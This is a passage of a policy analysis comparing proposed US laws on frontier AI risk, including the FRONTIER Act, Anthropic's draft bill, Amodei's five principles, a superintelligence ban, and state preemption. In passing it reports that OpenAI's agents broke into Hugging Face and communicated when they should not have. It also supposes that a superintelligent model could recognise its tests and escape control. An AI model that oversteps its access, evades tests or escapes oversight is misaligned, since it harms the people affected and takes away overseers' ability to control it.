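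An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, shows how little a government might do with compulsory access to AI models. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the National Security Agency would test a model and share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The developer would not need approval to release the model, and would not have to fix any problems the tests found.

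That is weaker than a licence, but a company that released a model after a written warning from the agency would have trouble persuading a court that it had taken reasonable care. The bill also covers models based on what they can do, not on how much compute was used to train them. This avoids the problems of a fixed compute threshold, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

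### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have preempted state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's requirements for safety frameworks closely tracked those in state laws, and that its requirements for release reports and confidential risk reports were also similar.

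On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the new bill cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large developers.

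The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of any tier below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
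| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

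As in Illinois, the annual audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

#### What counts as good enough

The verifier's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

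**0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion**

The model would pass if its benefits were worth more than $10 billion. A regulator in aviation or nuclear power would never accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster on those grounds. The standard accounts for what people lose when a useful product is delayed, which critics say safety rules ignore. But it lets a developer impose more danger on the public if its model is more useful, even if the people who benefit are not the people at risk. Verifiers would also disagree about the probability of disaster, and a tenfold difference in their estimates would usually determine whether the model passes.

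#### What happens after a bad report

The verifier must report at least every six months, to the company and to a new Under Secretary for AI Security at the Department of Commerce. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations. The verifier then has a week to say whether the response is adequate, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when a fix is mandatory.

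If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the company to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask the department for a hearing, but courts generally can't review the order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Final orders last 90 days and can be renewed if the danger persists. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, about an eighth of the daily revenue of a developer that earns $30 billion a year. People who wilfully disobey could go to prison.

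This power is strong but applies only in narrow circumstances, because the bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California does. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that level of harm, so it probably would not have allowed the Secretary to stop OpenAI's tests. However, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because the bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. The LessWrong post similarly concludes: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

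#### Gaps in the text

The Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If researchers learn to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, Congress will have to pass another law to cover it. A developer with huge research spending but almost no sales would also stay in the lowest tier.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for clients, so an administration that disliked the law could keep the duty from starting by licensing nobody. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier could therefore lose its licence but would not have to pay damages.

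Senators from both parties have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September version would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, although it was then the most likely to pass that year.

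### How Anthropic's position changed

In 2025 Anthropic mainly asked Congress for transparency. By June 2026 it thought "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The framework it published that month would have required large developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. The government would have been able to block or deter releases that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would have risen with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as this framework.

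In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

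The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and a similar list of dangers. Critics were angry mainly about two differences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model and the company has to challenge the order, while under Anthropic's draft the department would first have had to persuade a federal court. The draft would also have required evaluators only to register with the department, not to earn a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

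There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. An official who can halt a company's main product overnight could use that power to punish a political opponent, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over what it regarded as an abuse of government power. A judge can also act within a day or two in an emergency. Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to defend, since their judgement would be most of the evidence the judge had.

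Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A month later, Amodei's principles for legislation also came closer to the critics' position on the other two points.

### Amodei's five principles

#### Risk assessment before release

Amodei's first principle would require a company to assess risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators. Stanton (2026) sets out the principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

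Amodei notes that Anthropic has long supported such requirements for models that companies sell. Moving the duty to the start of training would cover models that never go on sale, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would also tie the assessment to the decision to start training, whereas under California's system of quarterly summaries, a company could start using a model in January and first mention it to the state in April.

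Warning signs can appear after training has begun, as they did at OpenAI, so a statute based on this principle should also specify when a company must repeat the assessment. The principle also sets no limit that the result has to meet, so on its own it would let a company identify and record a serious danger and still proceed.

#### Testing and the power to block

The second principle would add the missing consequence by letting the government block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for risks related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Any decision to block would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process", which Amodei wants in order to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

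This goes further than the October draft, because an unacceptable risk need not be imminent and the evaluators would need a licence. But Congress would have to define "unacceptable", the most important word. It could use the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks, a numerical limit like the one in aviation, or a list of abilities that no model may have without specified safeguards.

According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, Amodei also wants auditors to stage simulated attacks to see how well a company protects its model weights. This is a better test than reading the company's security policy because it shows whether the protections work in practice.

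#### Evaluators inside the company

Under the third principle, every frontier developer would have to admit evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic already gives such access to staff from METR, but can withdraw it. An auditor who visits once a year sees the documents the company has prepared. An evaluator working at OpenAI every day might have heard in May 2026 that the company's agents were communicating when they shouldn't, though only if the evaluator sat near the right team.

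#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Companies already use AI to speed up AI research. Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself without human involvement, would be dangerous. One remedy he suggests is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models.

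The rule would matter most when development is fastest. Suppose a company must wait 60 days before starting on its next model. The wait would make each generation 20 per cent longer if a model takes 300 days to build, but three times as long if AI has cut the building time to 30 days. In practice the delay would be smaller, because the company could start the next model with help from an older one. Regulators would also need to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over how much AI was accelerating its research suggests this would be contentious.

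#### Pacing the whole industry

Amodei's last principle is that the law should moderate how quickly AI's abilities advance across the industry. The government would block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea a few hours later. They wrote that progress beyond successive thresholds should require a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place".

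This principle would turn the companies' own capability thresholds into public law. A developer could no longer justify weakening a threshold by pointing out that its competitors had none, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. But someone would have to choose the thresholds and decide how much safety must improve for a given improvement in ability. Nobody has a unit for measuring either, so this principle is the furthest from one Congress could enact.

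Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called them regulatory capture. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but objects to its underlying assumption that careful developers can make the risks of much more powerful AI very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

### The case for a ban

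Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The best argument for such a ban is that risk assessment works only if testers can detect the dangers and safeguards can contain them. A system much more intelligent than its testers might recognise every test and escape in a way no engineer had thought of, and one failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it. METR agreed that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because their abilities were limited, which by definition would not be true of a superintelligent model.

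A ban would still require risk assessment, however, because officials would have to test systems to find out which ones had the forbidden traits. Companies would have a reason not to look for those traits, which are also hard to define. Reason's article argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, the public would lose real benefits to prevent a danger those systems may not pose. An American ban also would not bind developers in China.

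Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He and supporters of a ban therefore disagree partly about whether anyone can build it safely, and it would help if both named the evidence that would change their minds. They are closest on recursive self-improvement. In November Casar called a narrower ban on it a priority for the next Congress, and Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent it.

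| Option | Who assesses | Who decides | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company and the auditors it hires | Company | Whatever the directors choose |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | National Security Agency | Company | Agency offers guidance |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, auditor and, for the very largest, a licensed verifier | Company, unless the risk is imminent | Company must respond to the verifier; Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |
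| Anthropic's October draft | Company and registered evaluators | Company, unless a court steps in | Commerce can ask a court to block the model if catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's principles | Company, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government, if the risk is unacceptable | Government can block training, internal use or release |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Government, to identify forbidden systems | Congress, in advance | The system is illegal |

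### The dispute over preemption

Almost every serious federal proposal raises the question of what happens to the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. On catastrophic risk, states could no longer impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The clause has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft, which was limited to three years.

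Rep. Jay Obernolte wants "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Catastrophic risks cross state borders, and companies waste effort when they have to describe the same danger to several governments in different formats. The federal government can also see classified intelligence that a state emergency office can't.

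The state laws are fairly similar so far, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. A developer can usually satisfy all three by meeting the strictest. The similarity also means states would lose fairly little today if Congress replaced their laws with the FRONTIER Act. The Act covers companies with much lower revenue than the state laws do, requires audits in every state, and allows fines of $1 million for each day of a violation.

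Opponents worry more about limiting what states could do later. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September want federal rules to be a floor, with states free to build on them. Amodei now says that any federal law should be "primarily" a floor, and Mowshowitz would accept only the narrowest preemption of laws on frontier safety. The states acted on frontier AI while Congress was still arguing. If they lose the power to add duties, a danger that Congress has overlooked may go unaddressed until Congress notices it.

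The clause also creates problems of timing and enforcement. It would apparently take effect as soon as the FRONTIER Act became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If courts read "new substantive obligations" to include existing state laws, as the sponsors seem to intend, there could be months when nobody could enforce either set of rules. Afterwards, enforcement would depend heavily on a Commerce Department whose leaders might not want to regulate. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

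A state might also avoid the clause, which covers disclosure, audits and incident reports. If a state forbade companies to release an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's legislature once voted to do, it could argue that the clause did not preempt its law. Congress could avoid years of litigation by saying whether it means to allow such bans. It could also delay preemption until the federal duties are in force, and let it expire after three years unless renewed.

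### The Congress that sits from January 2027

None of these bills seems likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority".

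President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful. She thinks Republicans have noticed the results of doing nothing and may now cooperate on a safety law.

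If the president vetoed a binding statute, developers would still be subject to state laws. The White House wants to preempt state AI laws, but it probably can't do so permanently without an act of Congress. Democrats could offer preemption in exchange for binding federal duties, and the two sides would then negotiate how strict the duties would be and how long preemption would last.
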